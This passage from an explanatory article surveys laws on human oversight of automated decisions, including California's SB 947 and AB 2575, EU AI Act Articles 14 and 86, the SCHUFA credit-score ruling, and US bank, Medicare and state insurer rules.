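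*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes another new law, SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output. This would help a nurse whom software had flagged as a poor performer, but not one whose human manager issues a reprimand for overriding a sepsis alert.

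AB 2575 also lost a provision that might have improved nurses' overrides. The June version would have let nurses request a summary of how a system produces its outputs, along with its known limitations and how well it performs. Ortega had already removed a requirement to list the system's inputs, and the final bill had no disclosure duties. Knowing an algorithm's inputs helped people in the demand forecasting experiment, so that list could have been more useful than a general statement that nurses may disagree.

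Some of this information may reach hospitals anyway. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes SB 503, a law on biased clinical software that also takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to document a system's training data, performance and limitations for the hospitals that use it. Nurses would benefit only if their hospital passed the information on.

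### Who pays when nobody overrides?

The other part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits. Suppose a sepsis model gives a sick patient a low score, the nurse trusts it, and the patient is seriously injured. The developer could argue that the nurse's failure to override the score was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's mistake and the harm. AB 2575 would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system.

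Suppose a jury values the harm at $1 million and finds the developer 60 percent at fault and the hospital 40 percent, and each pays only its own share. The developer would pay $600,000 without the defence and nothing if the defence succeeded. The bill would have let defendants argue that someone else was partly to blame, or that they had taken reasonable precautions such as clear warnings about the system's limits. It would not have changed malpractice suits against individual clinicians, so a nurse could still have been liable.

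California law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom did not mention the new restriction in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

A liability rule like this gives developers a reason to reduce the errors that nurses are supposed to catch, instead of adding a warning that clinicians must check everything. It doesn't directly change how much weight a nurse's judgment gets, and it could leave nurses with more false alarms to investigate. Missed cases cost a developer much more in court than false alarms do, so a developer might lower the alert threshold.

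### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts much of the responsibility on the system's developer. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output in any situation. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

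High-risk uses include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, setting risk and prices in life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. The AI Act originally gave these dates for the duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed later ones:

| Use | Original date | Latest date under the Commission's proposal |
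|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A lender or hospital should check the current text of the Act before relying on either column.

Article 14 goes further than AB 1979 because it covers the design of the software. A triage aid that doesn't let users enter a different level would clearly break it. But an override button that nobody presses might satisfy it, and Article 14 doesn't protect employees who press it. Awareness of bias is a weak safeguard by itself, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate and followed it anyway. The requirement that overseers have real authority is more promising, especially if regulators check how often overseers change a decision and what happens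 to them afterwards.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, can also ask the organisation to explain the system's role in that decision. An applicant refused a loan could use this to find out whether an underwriter had looked at anything besides the score.

### SCHUFA and the score a lender follows

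The clearest legal rule about the weight given to a score comes from a German loan refusal. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a bank a customer's score, and the bank refused the loan. The customer asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of the data behind it. SCHUFA told the customer the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

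The argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. If the decision was the bank's and an employee had signed it, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, because the bank could say that a person had decided and the bureau could say that it had made no decision.

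The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Suppose two banks buy the same score, and an employee at each signs every refusal. Employees at the first bank approve 1 in 100 applicants with low scores, while those at the second phone the applicants and approve 30 in 100. The score is probably an automated decision at the first bank, but the bureau has a much better argument that it isn't one at the second. The court set no percentage, and a low approval rate isn't conclusive, since careful employees might examine every file and agree with the score.

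Lenders can still use scores in this way if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. When they rely on the contract or on consent, the customer can ask for a human to intervene, present their own view and contest the decision. The carpenter with the court judgment could therefore raise the dispute over bad timber. The lender's employee would have to consider it, but could still refuse the loan.

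SCHUFA is unusual because the weight a lender gives the score has a legal consequence. A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to give its underwriters real influence. That could lead to worse decisions, because underwriters in the car loan experiment did much worse than an algorithm on risky, complex loans. The lender would do better to concentrate human review on applicants who can supply facts the score lacks.

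In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it easier to check a score's influence on a decision. In a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. One way to explain this is to show how different data would have changed the result, which resembles the method for measuring how much weight a system gives human judgment.

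### Banks and insurers in the United States

American bank regulators mostly treat overrides as a matter of risk management. The OCC's 2026 guidance on model risk rescinded its 1997 advice to cap them. Guidance from 2011 told banks to track how overrides performed and suggested that a model may need rebuilding if overrides are frequent or consistently improve its results.

That is good advice when underwriters keep correcting the same mistake, such as a failure to count rent payments. It is less useful for the carpenter, because a better formula can't include information from a conversation that hasn't happened yet. Supervisory guidance also doesn't give underwriters a right to override the system or applicants a right to human review. It can still affect how much weight human judgment gets, because a bank that expects examiners to question every override may discourage its staff from making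 them.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give applicants the specific main reasons for a refusal, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. If the reason given were "court judgment," the carpenter would know which fact to explain, but the act does not require the bank to listen to the explanation.

The rules for private Medicare plans are stricter. Since 2024, plans have had to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan issues a denial on medical grounds, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, clarified in February 2024 that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but a plan can't end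 coverage on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's current condition.

This does more than name a responsible physician, because it requires new evidence about the patient that could contradict the prediction. But it doesn't specify how much weight that evidence gets, and it applies only to the decision to end coverage, not to the timing of the review. A tool like nH Predict could therefore still influence how early a patient's case is reviewed.

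States have added their own rules for insurers. A California law in force since 2025 prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another qualified professional. A doctor who approves denials in batches might satisfy a requirement like this. Arizona goes further by requiring the medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Regulators could check compliance by looking at how long each review took and how often directors disagreed with the software.
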